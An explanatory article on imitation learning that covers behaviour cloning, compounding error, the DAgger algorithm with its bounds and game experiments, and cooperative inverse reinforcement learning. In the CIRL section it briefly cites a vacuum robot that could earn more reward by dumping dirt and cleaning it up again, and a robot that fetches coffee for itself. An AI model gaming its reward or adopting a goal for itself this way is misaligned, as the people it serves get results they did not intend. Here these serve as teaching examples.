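# DAgger and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as interactive alternatives to fixed demonstrations

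## Learning from a fixed set of demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from the behaviour of someone who can already do it. It suits tasks that people find easier to show than to write down as rules, such as judging how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from the robot learning survey *Physical AI* (2026). Driving is the classic case. In the late 1980s, engineers at Carnegie Mellon University trained ALVINN, a small neural network, to turn camera images into steering commands. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) counts ALVINN among the field's earliest successes and reports that the network, which had a single hidden layer of five units, steered a vehicle across North America.

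In the simplest form of learning from demonstrations, an expert performs a task several times and the learner trains only on recordings of those runs. Two well-known methods keep the expert involved for longer. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) lets the learner act and asks the expert what the learner should have done in the situations it reached. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) treats the human and the robot as two players who receive the same reward, which only the human knows. The two methods address different limitations of fixed recordings.

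### States, actions and policies

For a car that steers itself along a road, the *state* at a given moment is everything about the car and its surroundings that affects what happens next, such as the car's position, heading and speed and the bend ahead. An *action* is something the car can do in that state. In the teaching example in Janson's *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (2024), the action is a steering angle between −1 and 1. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. The *horizon*, T, is the number of steps in one run of the task. A controller that picks a new angle ten times a second takes 100 steps in ten seconds, so even a short drive has a long horizon.

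Chance also affects where an action leads, for example through a gust of wind or a patch of wet road. If the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the car got there, the set-up is a Markov decision process.

Policies are compared by a score, which can be a *reward* that the agent tries to maximize or a *cost* that it tries to minimize; the two differ only in sign. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) assigns each step a cost between 0 and 1 and writes J(π) for the expected total cost of following a policy π for T steps. If the cost is 1 for every step the car spends off the road and 0 otherwise, J(π) is the expected number of off-road steps, and the total for any run is at most T. The learner sees what the expert did but may never see these costs.

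The car often cannot observe the full state either, as when a lorry in front hides the junction beyond it. A partially observable Markov decision process, or *POMDP*, is a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. The agent acts on its beliefs, which are the probabilities it assigns to the hidden part, and revises them as evidence comes in. The hidden part can also be where the passenger wants to go. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced CIRL, cites earlier work that modelled a person's goal as hidden state, and extends the idea from a single goal to a whole reward function.

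### Two ways to use a recording

A *demonstration* is a record of the states an expert passed through and the action the expert took in each. *Behaviour cloning* applies ordinary supervised learning to these state-action pairs, treating each as a separate training example. For a self-driving car, the input is the camera image and the target output is the expert's steering angle. The designer chooses a class of policies, such as all neural networks of a certain shape, and searches it for the policy with the smallest average loss on the recorded pairs. The loss can count the states in which the policy and the expert choose different actions (the 0-1 loss), square the difference between their steering angles, or penalise the policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. Training uses no reward and does not require driving the car.

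*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) uses the same recordings to work out what the driver was trying to achieve. It infers a reward from the driver's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. The learner can then use the inferred reward to plan for itself. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose designers used demonstrations to recover a cost for different features of the terrain, so that the robot could plan its footsteps on new ground. However, in a lecture at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, Cevher (2025) lists behaviour cloning as needing only recorded demonstrations, whereas IRL also needs access to the environment and scales poorly.

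Inferring reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are related. The standard assumption, *demonstration by expert*, is that the human maximises reward as if alone, ignoring what the robot learns. Some IRL methods relax this by treating the human as "noisily" expert. Every action is then possible, but its probability grows exponentially with its value, so small mistakes are more common than large ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues class these methods as variations on the same assumption because the noisy expert still ignores what the robot learns.

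### The states that the expert never reached

A careful driver keeps near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain thousands of images from there and hardly any from the verge. A cloned policy that drifts half a metre to one side receives an image unlike its training examples, has little basis for choosing its next steering angle, and may well drift further. This is *compounding error*, in which one wrong action leads to states the data do not cover, where more wrong actions follow. Recording enough driving to cover every situation would solve the problem, but as Osa and colleagues note, that usually takes too much time and money.

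The problem can also arise when a policy's previous actions are among its inputs. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns to stop at a yellow light. In the recordings, a driver who was braking a moment ago is nearly always still braking, so the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly and the learner comes to rely on it. If the car then brakes once by mistake on the road, that action becomes an input at the next step and causes the car to keep braking. Testing on held-out recordings would not reveal the problem, because those recordings also come from the expert's driving.

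Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Let ε be the learner's error rate on the expert's states, that is, the probability that it picks a different action from the expert at a randomly chosen step of an expert run. Write π* for the expert's policy. Then, in the form in which Ross and colleagues restated the theorem a year later,

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

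The extra loss from copying the expert grows at most with the square of the horizon, T. Suppose the expert and the learner drive identical cars and encounter the same random events. They pass through the same states until they first choose differently. The expected number of disagreements over T steps along the expert's route is Tε, so the probability of at least one is at most Tε. If there are none, the learner incurs the same loss as the expert. If there is at least one, the learner could at worst incur the maximum loss of 1 at every step, or T in total, where the expert would have incurred none. The expected extra loss is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε. Syed and Schapire prove a closely similar result by the same argument in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*.

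If T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the learner agrees with the expert 999 times in 1,000. The probability that a run contains a mistake is at most 0.1, and the extra cost is at most 0.1 × 100 = 10, where the worst possible run has a cost of 100. If mistakes did not compound and each added one unit of cost, the limit would be 0.1. Doubling the horizon to 200 steps quadruples the limit from 10 to 40. With an error rate of 0.01, the limit at 100 steps is 100, the highest cost any run can have, so the bound guarantees nothing for a policy that matches the expert 99 percent of the time.

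Some problems come very close to the limit. Janson gives one with three states. The right action at the start leads to a state where the agent receives a reward of 1 at every remaining step. The wrong action leads to a state with no reward, which the learned policy never leaves. The expert never enters that state, so the demonstrations don't show how to get out of it. Suppose the learned policy takes the wrong action at the first step with probability Tε and makes no other mistake on the expert's route. Its average error rate is ε, but it loses T − 1 units of reward with probability Tε. With the numbers above, the expected loss is 0.1 × 99 = 9.9.

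The total loss is greatest when all the mistakes happen at the first step, because a later error affects fewer of the remaining steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) explains the quadratic growth by adding up the losses according to when the first error occurs, assuming the same chance of error at every step and a learner that never recovers. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the sum is about 4.9, which is roughly half the worst-case limit and about fifty times the loss without compounding.

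The bound assumes a given error rate, regardless of how the learner reached it, so it is easy to read too much into it. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that on the example Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic growth, behaviour cloning from a single demonstration performs as well as the expert. A policy with a small error rate can perform badly on that example, but behaviour cloning would not choose it. How errors grow also depends on the kind of task. According to the review of earlier work in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), a different training loss can remove the harmful dependence on the horizon when actions are discrete, but in continuous control errors can grow exponentially whatever the learning procedure.

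The effect does appear in practice. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports an experiment that varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps. Even after adjustment for run length and for each policy's error in predicting actions, the shortfall of the cloned policies depended strongly on the horizon, while the shortfall of policies trained with DAgger depended on it more weakly. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) notes that DAgger remains a standard remedy among robot engineers. Another is to have the policy commit to several actions at a time, so that it makes fewer decisions and has fewer chances to err.

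### The goals that the recordings leave open

Even if the recordings covered every stretch of road and every position on it, the learner might still not know what the driver wanted. Someone who stays in the slow lane at a steady speed may be saving fuel, may dislike overtaking, or may be leaving at the next exit. A reward that is the same everywhere also fits the recordings, because every way of driving maximises it equally well. Early IRL methods, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe them, compute constraints on the rewards under which the observed behaviour would be optimal. Many rewards generally satisfy these constraints, and the methods select one by a rule of thumb. A wrong choice may do no harm until conditions change, for example when the exit is closed and the car has to decide what to do instead.

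"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" uses a coffee example to show two flaws in having a robot watch a person, infer the person's reward and act on it. One is easy to fix. The robot can infer from a person's morning behaviour that the person wants coffee, but if it adopts that reward as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. It should instead aim to get the person what the person wants, using the inferred reward as information about what that is.

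The other flaw is that an efficient demonstration is a poor lesson. A person making coffee as efficiently as possible won't visit the backup supplies if there is coffee to hand, or show the robot what to do about a pot that has stood too long on the heating plate. Someone who wanted the robot to learn would stop to show it both. The robot might also ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making a cup under guidance and get it wrong. Standard IRL doesn't allow for any of this, because it assumes that each of the person's actions is the best step towards making coffee. From a detour to the store cupboard, it could even wrongly infer that the person values being there.

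Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the same thing in a small simulation, where a grid has two areas of high reward and a robot has to learn where they are. An expert demonstration teaches the robot little beyond where the reward is highest. A demonstration designed to teach covers both areas and improves the robot's estimate of the reward. More expert demonstrations would not have helped much, since an expert with the same starting point and goal would keep taking the same route.

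DAgger and CIRL address different problems: DAgger addresses the gap in coverage, and CIRL the gap in the robot's information about the goal. A DAgger expert tells the car which way to steer from the verge, but need not specify the destination. The car may therefore learn to stay on the road perfectly and still take a passenger to the expert's destination rather than the passenger's own. In CIRL, the person's actions serve as evidence about the destination, but a robot that has inferred the destination correctly can still end up in the ditch if it steers badly.

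## How DAgger queries an expert during training

Dean Pomerleau, who built ALVINN, wrote in 1988 that a driving network needs examples of returning to the middle of the road as well as examples of accurate driving (quoted in Osa and colleagues' survey). His remedies included synthetic training examples, according to Bagnell's *An Invitation to Imitation* (2015). Inventing examples requires someone to guess which mistakes the policy will make. DAgger removes this guesswork because the expert labels the states that the policy reaches in its own driving.

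### Forward training, SEARN and SMILe

DAgger had three forerunners that also trained a policy on states it had helped to bring about. In forward training, which Ross and Bagnell introduced in 2010, the learner has a separate policy for every step of the run. The first policy trains on what the expert does at step 1. The engineers then let that policy act for one step, hand control to the expert, and train a second policy on what the expert does at step 2. They repeat this process up to the last step, T. In a driving task, if the third policy tends to drift to the right, the fourth trains on images from the right of the lane, so it can learn from the expert how to steer back. The drawback is that every step needs its own policy. A ten-second drive at ten decisions a second needs 100 policies, trained in order, and if training stops halfway, the car has no policy for the second half. Forward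 training also doesn't suit drives of no fixed length, because they have no set last step at which training can end.

SEARN came from a different field, structured prediction, in which a program makes a series of connected decisions, such as tagging each word in a sentence with its part of speech. Earlier tags serve as inputs to later ones, so one wrong tag can lead to more errors, much as a wrong turn of the wheel does in driving. *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) cites a worst-case example by Matti Kääriäinen with only two possible tags, in which the program errs 1 percent of the time when given the correct previous tag. By his formula, it makes about 29 errors in a sequence of 100 when it has to rely on its own previous tags.

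SEARN starts with a policy that reads the right answers off the training data and gradually replaces it with learned classifiers. In each round, the program runs the current policy. In every state, it tries each available action, completes the sequence from there, and records how much worse the result is than with the best action. It then trains a new classifier on these differences and adds it to the mixture with a small probability β of being used. For each action, the program randomly draws which member of the mixture to use.

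For T = 100, Daumé and colleagues' theorem sets β at one in a million and requires about nine million rounds. They call these settings pessimistic and in practice tune β on separate data. Robots face a more basic obstacle because, as Osa and colleagues point out, returning to an earlier state is often infeasible in the physical world. A program can go back to the seventh word and try another tag, but a car can't return to the same spot at the same speed to try another steering angle.

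SMILe, the other method in Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper, needs only the expert's preferred action in each state. It begins with the expert in full control. Each round trains a new policy on the states reached by the current mix of expert and learned policies, then gives the new policy a fraction α of the expert's remaining probability of acting. After n rounds, the expert still acts with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. The designer can stop after any round, remove the expert and scale up the learned policies' probabilities to sum to 1.

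SMILe keeps every policy in the mixture, including the bad ones, and gives each new policy a smaller share than the one before. The first policy, an ordinary behaviour clone, therefore has the largest share. With α = 0.1 and 20 rounds, the clone still chooses about one action in nine, while the newest policy chooses only about one in 65. A car driven by this mixture can steer well one moment and badly the next. SMILe's guarantee also requires the number of rounds to grow slightly faster than T².

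### The algorithm line by line

DAgger keeps one policy at a time and trains it on everything collected so far. The dataset starts empty, and any policy will do as a placeholder for the first learned policy, π̂₁. As Ross and colleagues set out the algorithm, round i then has five steps:

1. Form a driving policy, πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ. At each moment the expert's action controls the car with probability βᵢ, and the learned policy's action controls it the rest of the time.
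2. Drive one or more runs of T steps with πᵢ.
3. Collect an expert label for every state in those runs, that is, the action the expert considers right there.
4. Add the new pairs of states and labels to the pairs from all earlier rounds.
5. Train the next policy, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on the whole dataset by ordinary supervised learning.

After N rounds the designer compares the learned policies on validation data and keeps the best one.

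Usually β₁ = 1, which makes the first round a normal demonstration and the first trained policy a behaviour clone. In the simplest version, βᵢ is 0 in every later round, so there is nothing to tune. The expert's share, βᵢ, can instead decline gradually. If it halves each time, the expert controls half the steps in the second round and a quarter in the third. A gradual decline can help because early policies have seen little data and may reach states that a better policy would never visit, and labels for those states are of little use. The theory requires only that the average of the βᵢ over all rounds approaches zero.

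The expert keeps providing labels even when βᵢ is 0. Bagnell stresses that the computer records the expert's steering angle without applying it, so the expert watches the car go wrong and keeps showing how to correct it. In forward training, by contrast, the expert drives. DAgger's expert must also be available throughout training and able to judge situations the learner created. In the 2011 version, the expert labels every state of every run, though later variants need fewer labels, in one case a single label per round.

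DAgger ends by selecting the policy that performs best on validation data, because the last policy it trains may not be the best. Bagnell reports that the last one is often good enough in practice.

### Two rounds with a drifting car

Suppose the steering angle runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and the road has a long right-hand bend. In the first demonstration, the expert drives for 100 steps and stays within a few centimetres of the middle of the lane. The labels are close to 0 on the straight and about 0.3 in the bend. The clone trained on them steers slightly too little in the bend, at 0.2.

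In the second round, the clone drives. It steers 0.2, and the car soon drifts half a metre left of the middle. The expert labels that position 0.5, but the clone has no training image from there and steers 0.2 again. A metre out, the label is 0.8, and a moment later the left wheels leave the road. Because the labels did not affect the steering, the run contains examples from every distance on the way out. A driver who took over at the first sign of trouble would have recorded how to recover from half a metre, but not from a metre.

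The dataset now has 200 pairs, and the next policy trains on all of them. It learns to steer 0.3 from the middle of the bend, and more sharply the further left the car is. Training only on the second round would be risky because that round has many examples of sharp right turns and fewer of ordinary driving. Bagnell explains that keeping the old data prevents the policy from forgetting situations it has already learned to handle.

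The new policy drives the third round. It starts to run wide, turns back sharply, and overshoots to the right of the lane, where neither the expert nor the clone has been. The expert labels those states with steering to the left, and the dataset grows to 300 pairs. Each round thus collects labels for the latest policy's mistakes.

### Why at least one policy does well

DAgger aims to find a policy that agrees with the expert on the states the policy itself reaches. Searching for one directly is hard because every change to the policy also changes the states used to judge it. DAgger avoids this by fixing the states within each round, using states from finished runs that stay the same whichever policy the designer tests on them.

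Ross and colleagues use this to treat imitation as *online learning*, a repeated game in which the learner commits to a choice each round and then finds out the loss of every possible choice. Here the choice is a policy. In the simple version, the learned policy does all the driving after the first round, so π̂ᵢ produces the states from round i. If ℓᵢ(π) is the average loss of a policy π on those states, then ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) measures how badly π̂ᵢ imitates the expert while driving. The key insight, according to *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022), is that the learner's losses in the online game add up to the total imitation loss of its policies.

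The learner's average *regret* after N rounds is the gap between its average loss and that of the best fixed policy in hindsight:

(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) − min over π of (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π) = γ_N.

With a *no-regret algorithm*, this gap shrinks to zero or below as the number of rounds grows. The learner can still make mistakes, as long as it does about as well on average as the single policy it would have chosen after seeing all the data.

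Retraining on all past data is an online method called Follow-The-Leader, because in each round the learner picks the policy that would have done best so far. It has no regret if that policy changes slowly enough. After 50 rounds, the next round makes up only about 2 percent of the data. If the loss is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upward at least as steeply as some fixed parabola, such a small addition can change the best policy only slightly. The policy chosen before round 51 therefore does nearly as well on that round as the policy chosen after it. The shortfall in round i is of order 1/i, so the average over N rounds is of order (log N)/N.

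This argument holds even if an opponent makes each new round as hard as possible for the learner. It therefore also holds when the learner's own driving determines what comes next, which violates the usual assumptions of supervised learning.

Let ε be the average loss of the best fixed policy in hindsight. The learned policies' average loss on the states they visit is then at most ε + γ_N, so at least one of them meets this bound. A policy picked at random from the sequence also meets it in expectation. For example, if the best fixed policy disagrees with the expert in 1 percent of all collected states and the regret γ_N is half a percentage point, the learned policies disagree with the expert in at most 1.5 percent of the states they visit, on average.

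When the expert shares control during a round, the states no longer come from the learned policy alone. Ross and colleagues show that the difference between these states and those the learned policy would visit by itself is at most proportional to Tβᵢ. If βᵢ shrinks exponentially, the extra error is of order (log T)/N, which approaches zero as the number of rounds N grows.

According to Bagnell, either the supervised learning problem becomes too hard, so that no policy in the class fits the accumulated data, or DAgger finds a good policy during training. The designer would notice the first outcome as a high training error, a warning that behaviour cloning may not give.

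### What one mistake can cost

Agreement with the expert is only a means to driving well, so the proof needs a way to turn disagreements into costs. The *recovery cost*, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Formally, let Q(s, a) be the expected cost of the remaining steps if the car takes action a in state s and the expert chooses every action after that. Then u is a number such that

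Q(s, a) − Q(s, π*(s)) ≤ u

for every action a and every state s that the learned policy reaches.

The learned policy's extra cost over the expert can be bounded by comparing runs in which the policy drives the first k steps and the expert drives the rest. The expert drives the whole run when k = 0, and the policy does when k = T, so the difference in cost between these two runs is the sum of the differences between neighbouring values of k. With k = 39 and k = 40, for example, the policy drives the first 39 steps and the expert drives from step 41 onwards, so the runs differ only in who acts at step 40. If the policy and the expert would choose the same action there, the expected cost is the same. If not, it differs by at most u. The expected difference is therefore at most u times the probability that they disagree at step 40, in the states the policy reaches by then. Summing over all T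 steps gives a bound of uTε, where ε is now the policy's average error rate on its own states.

The T²ε bound for cloning is derived by assuming the worst possible outcome at every step after the first mistake. An error rate measured on the states the learner visits already includes the later mistakes, so each mistake can be counted separately as adding at most u to the total loss.

Putting the two parts together, Ross and colleagues show that at least one policy π in the sequence satisfies

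J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + O(1),

where ε is again the loss of the best fixed policy in hindsight and O(1) stands for an amount that does not grow with T. The loss has to be bounded, strongly convex and at least as large as the 0-1 loss. The expert's share of the driving must fall exponentially. The number of rounds has to be about uT, ignoring logarithmic factors, and each round needs enough runs to measure the loss exactly. The bound is only useful if the policy class contains a member with low loss on the states from all the rounds together.

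Suppose a wrong action adds one unit of cost immediately, and the expert then steers back so that the added cost falls by a third at each step. The total is u = 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 3. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the leading term of DAgger's bound is 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3. The corresponding bound for cloning is 10.

The comparison overstates DAgger's advantage, however, because the two error rates are measured on different states. The cloning rate is measured on images from the middle of the lane, while DAgger's is measured on all the states that a series of imperfect drivers reached, which a simple policy may fit less well. If DAgger's error rate were 0.01, its leading term would be 3, and at about 0.033 the advantage would disappear. The O(1) term could also be larger than 0.3 after uT rounds, although further rounds reduce the part of it that comes from regret. The results for both methods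 are upper bounds, so they do not predict how a particular car will drive.

DAgger has no advantage over cloning when u grows in proportion to T. On a narrow mountain road, one wrong turn can send the car over the edge. Even a perfect driver can't recover from that, so expert labels for the steps after the fall don't help. If each remaining step adds one unit of loss, u can be close to 100, and uTε comes to about 10, the same as for cloning.

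The value of u depends on the expert as well as the road, since a skilled driver can recover from a skid that a novice can't. It also depends on what counts as a cost. If the only cost is disagreement with the expert, u is at most 1, because disagreement stops once the expert takes over. Plain DAgger counts only disagreement, so it treats an error that scratches a wheel the same as one that causes a crash. Bagnell describes an extension that replaces the label with an estimate of the expert's future cost after each action, which requires more computation and data.

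With a limited number of runs per round, the number of rounds needed for the guarantee rises to the order of u²T², which is 90,000 for u = 3 and T = 100 before counting constants. Ross and colleagues think that a finer analysis could make the dependence on T nearly linear. Their own experiments used 20 rounds, so although the theory explains well why the method should work, it is a poor guide to how long training will take.

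Strong convexity is the condition most often missing in practice, because the loss of a neural network isn't even convex in its weights. Bagnell notes that the formal results cover only learners with known no-regret algorithms, such as linear predictors and kernel machines, but finds the method remarkably effective with other learners too. Any no-regret method can replace the retraining step with the same guarantee. Osa and colleagues mention gradient descent on each new batch as an option that takes less computation when the policy is complex and the dataset is large.

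Li and Zhang prove that when policies are classifiers and none in the policy class matches the expert exactly, an online learner that always chooses from that class cannot, in general, guarantee that its average regret will approach zero. Their method, LOGGER, avoids this limit by allowing policies from outside the class.

### A racing kart, Mario and handwritten words

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a reading task. In the first game, Super Tux Kart, a kart drives at a fixed speed round a track floating in space and can fall off at any point. A human player supplied the steering labels. The learner received each screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels and set the steering angle five times a second with a linear formula. Its training loss, a squared error with a penalty on large weights, is strongly convex, which satisfies that condition of the theory. Training lasted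 20 rounds of one lap each, with about 1,000 labels per lap.

Behaviour cloning did not improve as the expert drove more laps, because good laps are much alike. By Bagnell's account, it fell off the track three or four times a lap. SMILe still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds, which Ross and colleagues attributed partly to its choosing at random between good and bad policies. DAgger almost never fell after five rounds and never after 15, or about 15,000 labels. Behaviour cloning had just as many labels available and still fell off, so the difference must come from where the labels were collected.

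The kart game was a favourable case for DAgger partly because it puts the kart back in the middle of the track after a fall, so no mistake is final and recovery is easy. The learner trained and raced on the same track, so the results don't show how it would have handled a new one.

Super Mario Bros. was a harder test, because the game generated new stages at random. The learner chose which of four buttons to press (left, right, jump and speed) from a description of the screen with 27,152 yes-or-no features. The expert was a planning program that had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the outcome of each action. It supplied 5,000 labels in each of the 20 rounds. The score was the average distance Mario covered before he died, finished or ran out of time, on stages about 4,250 units long.

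The cloned policy tended to get Mario stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations contained no examples of standing right up against one. More demonstrations from the planner didn't help. DAgger's policies also got stuck at first, but training collected labels for that position, and the policies eventually learned to jump free.

DAgger reached an average distance of 2,980 when the planner controlled only the first round, and 3,030 when the planner's share of control halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that this small difference arose because Mario, without any help, spent much of the early rounds stuck in one place, producing thousands of nearly identical examples. An occasional action from the planner freed him to collect more varied ones. But too much help slowed learning. When the planner's share fell by only a tenth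 each round, the policy was still improving at the end of the experiment.

DAgger also did better than SMILe and every setting of SEARN in the Mario test. One SEARN setting completely replaced the old policy in each round with a classifier trained on the latest data, and its performance was unstable. This supports keeping the data from all earlier rounds, as DAgger does. Even in DAgger's best result, though, Mario stopped almost 30 percent short of the end of the stage on average.

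In the reading task, the program had to recognise about 6,600 handwritten words one letter at a time, from left to right. The correct letters served as the expert. A classifier that looked at each letter separately got 82 percent of the letters right. Adding the previous letter as an input, and always supplying the correct one during training, raised this to 83.6 percent. With DAgger, the classifier trained with its own guesses as the previous-letter input and reached 85.5 percent.

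The gain is smaller than in the games. Based on Ross and colleagues' description of the task, this may be because a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, the identity of the previous letter, and leaves the image of the next letter the same, whereas a steering error in the kart game changes the whole view. SEARN with complete replacement, which was very unstable in the Mario game, did about as well as DAgger on this task.

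Later work applied DAgger outside simulation. Bagnell describes a small aircraft that learned to fly between the trees of a dense forest from camera images, with a human pilot supplying the sideways velocity. It became nearly as good at this as the pilot. Most of its remaining crashes happened when it dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and then flew sideways into it while avoiding the next one. The policy reacted only to what was in the camera's view at that moment, so Bagnell proposed giving it a memory.

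## How cooperative inverse reinforcement learning works

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning addresses the question of what the expert is trying to achieve, which DAgger's labels leave open. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace this concern about purpose to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who give a task to a machine they can't easily interrupt should be sure they have given it the purpose they intend. Purposes are hard to write down correctly. In an example Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take from a well-known textbook, a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt can earn more by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. They propose leaving the purpose unwritten and letting the robot learn it from the human as it works.

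### Assistants that infer a hidden goal

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes the closest forerunner of CIRL, a model of computer assistants. A person picks a goal at the start of a task, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The person and the assistant take turns acting, and the assistant is judged only by the person's reward. The assistant can observe everything except the goal, which stays fixed until the task ends, so its problem is a POMDP with a single hidden variable.

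The assistant needs a model of the person, π(a | s, g), which gives the probability of action a in state s when the goal is g. Each time the person acts, the assistant multiplies the probability of each goal g by π(a | s, g) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose pancakes and salad are equally likely, and the cook reaches for the flour. If a pancake cook does that 60 percent of the time and a salad cook 10 percent of the time, the odds are now six to one in favour of pancakes. The assistant then chooses the action with the highest expected value across all the goals, on the simplifying assumption that it will know the goal after the next step.

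Under that assumption, an action whose only benefit is information, such as asking a question, has no value. Fern and colleagues argue that this often matters little, because a person who is heading for a goal soon reveals it. They also prove a guarantee for a restricted case in which the person can ignore the assistant's offers without penalty and accepts every offer that helps. The assistant makes the offer that would suit the most probable set of goals. If the person refuses, all of those goals are ruled out, and the person's actual choice rules out others, so each refusal eliminates at least half of the remaining probability. With eight equally likely goals, the assistant can make at most three wrong offers.

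Twelve graduate students tried the assistant in two games. In one, they crossed a grid of 49 squares with a door on every side of each square, and the assistant tried to open the right door in advance. Two versions of the assistant cut the number of actions by 51 and 55 percent. Opening doors at random would have cut it by 25 percent, and an assistant that knew the goal would have cut it by 78 percent, not 100, because the student always opened the first door. In a cooking game with eight recipes, the reductions were 54 and 64 percent. All these percentages are relative to the fewest actions a person could need alone, so the reduction relative to the students' unaided play may have been larger.

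Fern and colleagues treat the person as part of the environment, with a fixed policy that is "oblivious" to the assistant. They consider this good enough for many uses, but it cannot represent someone who opens a particular door to show the assistant where they are going. CIRL makes the human a second decision-maker, who can choose actions for their effect on the robot.

### The elements of the game

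Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game by eight elements. The table illustrates each one with an example from their paper, in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. In each pair of numbers, paperclips come first.

| Element | Meaning | Office example |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | how many paperclips and staples the human owns, and which round it is |
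| Aᴴ | the human's actions | make (0, 2), (1, 1) or (2, 0) |
| Aᴿ | the robot's actions | make (0, 90), (50, 50) or (90, 0) |
| P(s′ \| s, aᴴ, aᴿ) | the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | the first round leads to the second, and the second ends the game |
| Θ | the possible values of the reward parameter θ | every number from 0 to 1 |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | the reward for a step | θ for each paperclip made and 1 − θ for each staple |
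| P₀ | the probabilities of each starting state and each θ | no stock, and every θ equally likely |
| γ | the discount on later rewards, from 0 to 1 | 1, so that both rounds count in full |

Before the first step, a starting state and a value of θ are drawn at random from P₀. Only the human observes θ, but both players know P₀, so the robot knows which rewards are possible and how likely each one is. At every step, both players observe the state, choose their actions, and then see what the other has done. Both receive the same reward, and a random draw determines the next state. θ stays the same for the whole game.

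The robot "receives" a reward in the sense that the reward is used to judge its behavior, but the robot does not observe it. In the formal definition, the robot's policy depends only on past states and actions, while the human's policy also depends on θ. If the robot could observe its reward at each step, it could often work out θ without help. In the office game, for example, a human who makes two paperclips earns 2θ, so the robot could halve the reward to find θ.

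The *value* of a pair of policies is their expected total discounted reward, averaged over the random states and values of θ. An optimal pair has the highest possible value. It is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing policy alone, since any gain for one would be a gain for both. Researchers now usually call the game an *assistance game*. The difficulty comes entirely from the robot not knowing θ. If it did, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, the two players could plan as a single agent.

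### One reward for two players

In CIRL, the robot's objective stays the same throughout the game, and only its belief about θ changes. This keeps a robot that learns a person wants coffee from getting a cup for itself. The reward depends on the state of the world, which can include who has the coffee. In the office game, the stock consists of items the human owns, so the robot gains nothing by collecting staples for itself.

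Economists study a related difficulty, the principal–agent problem, in which an employer has to design wages or bonuses for an employee with their own wishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that misalignment in AI, by contrast, comes entirely from missing information, because a designer who could describe the right reward could program it in. CIRL assumes this by defining the robot's reward as the human's, so it doesn't cover a robot whose training has left it with some other objective.

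The human's total reward depends on the robot's later actions, which depend on what the robot believes about θ. The human can therefore benefit from an action that corrects the robot's belief, even if it earns less reward at the time. Similarly, the robot has a reason to ask about the button with the steam symbol if the answer is likely to improve the coffee enough to justify the interruption. These incentives to teach and learn arise even though the definition includes no separate reward for either. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), shows in a related model that uncertainty about the reward also gives a robot a reason to seek human supervision.

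In CIRL, a person also teaches the robot only what will help it enough later to justify the effort. Someone has more reason to show the robot the backup coffee supplies if they will use it every morning for a year than if they will use it once. Earlier research on optimal teaching treated efficient learning as the goal in itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a method by Cakmak and Lopes in which a teacher picks the starting points for an expert's demonstrations to reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward. Unlike a CIRL teacher, a teacher with that goal could work on teaching details of the reward that never affect what the robot does.

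### A coordinator who cannot see θ

Finding the best pair of policies can be extremely hard when both players have private information. In the general version of the problem, a decentralised POMDP, each player may observe something different at every step, and a good plan has to allow for everything the other might have seen. If a player receives one of two private signals per step, there are more than a million possible histories after 20 steps. General algorithms take time that is doubly exponential in the size of the problem.

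In CIRL, the only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem for a single decision-maker, using a method from earlier work on decentralised control. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ, for example "make two staples if θ is below 0.4". The human applies the rule to the true θ and acts. The coordinator works out which values of θ fit that action and issues the next instructions.

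The coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies. The robot has no private observations, so the coordinator can choose the robot's actions directly. For the human, the coordinator uses the history to issue the rule that the human's policy would follow at that point. The players don't need a real coordinator, because if both know the plan, each sees enough to work out the instructions alone.

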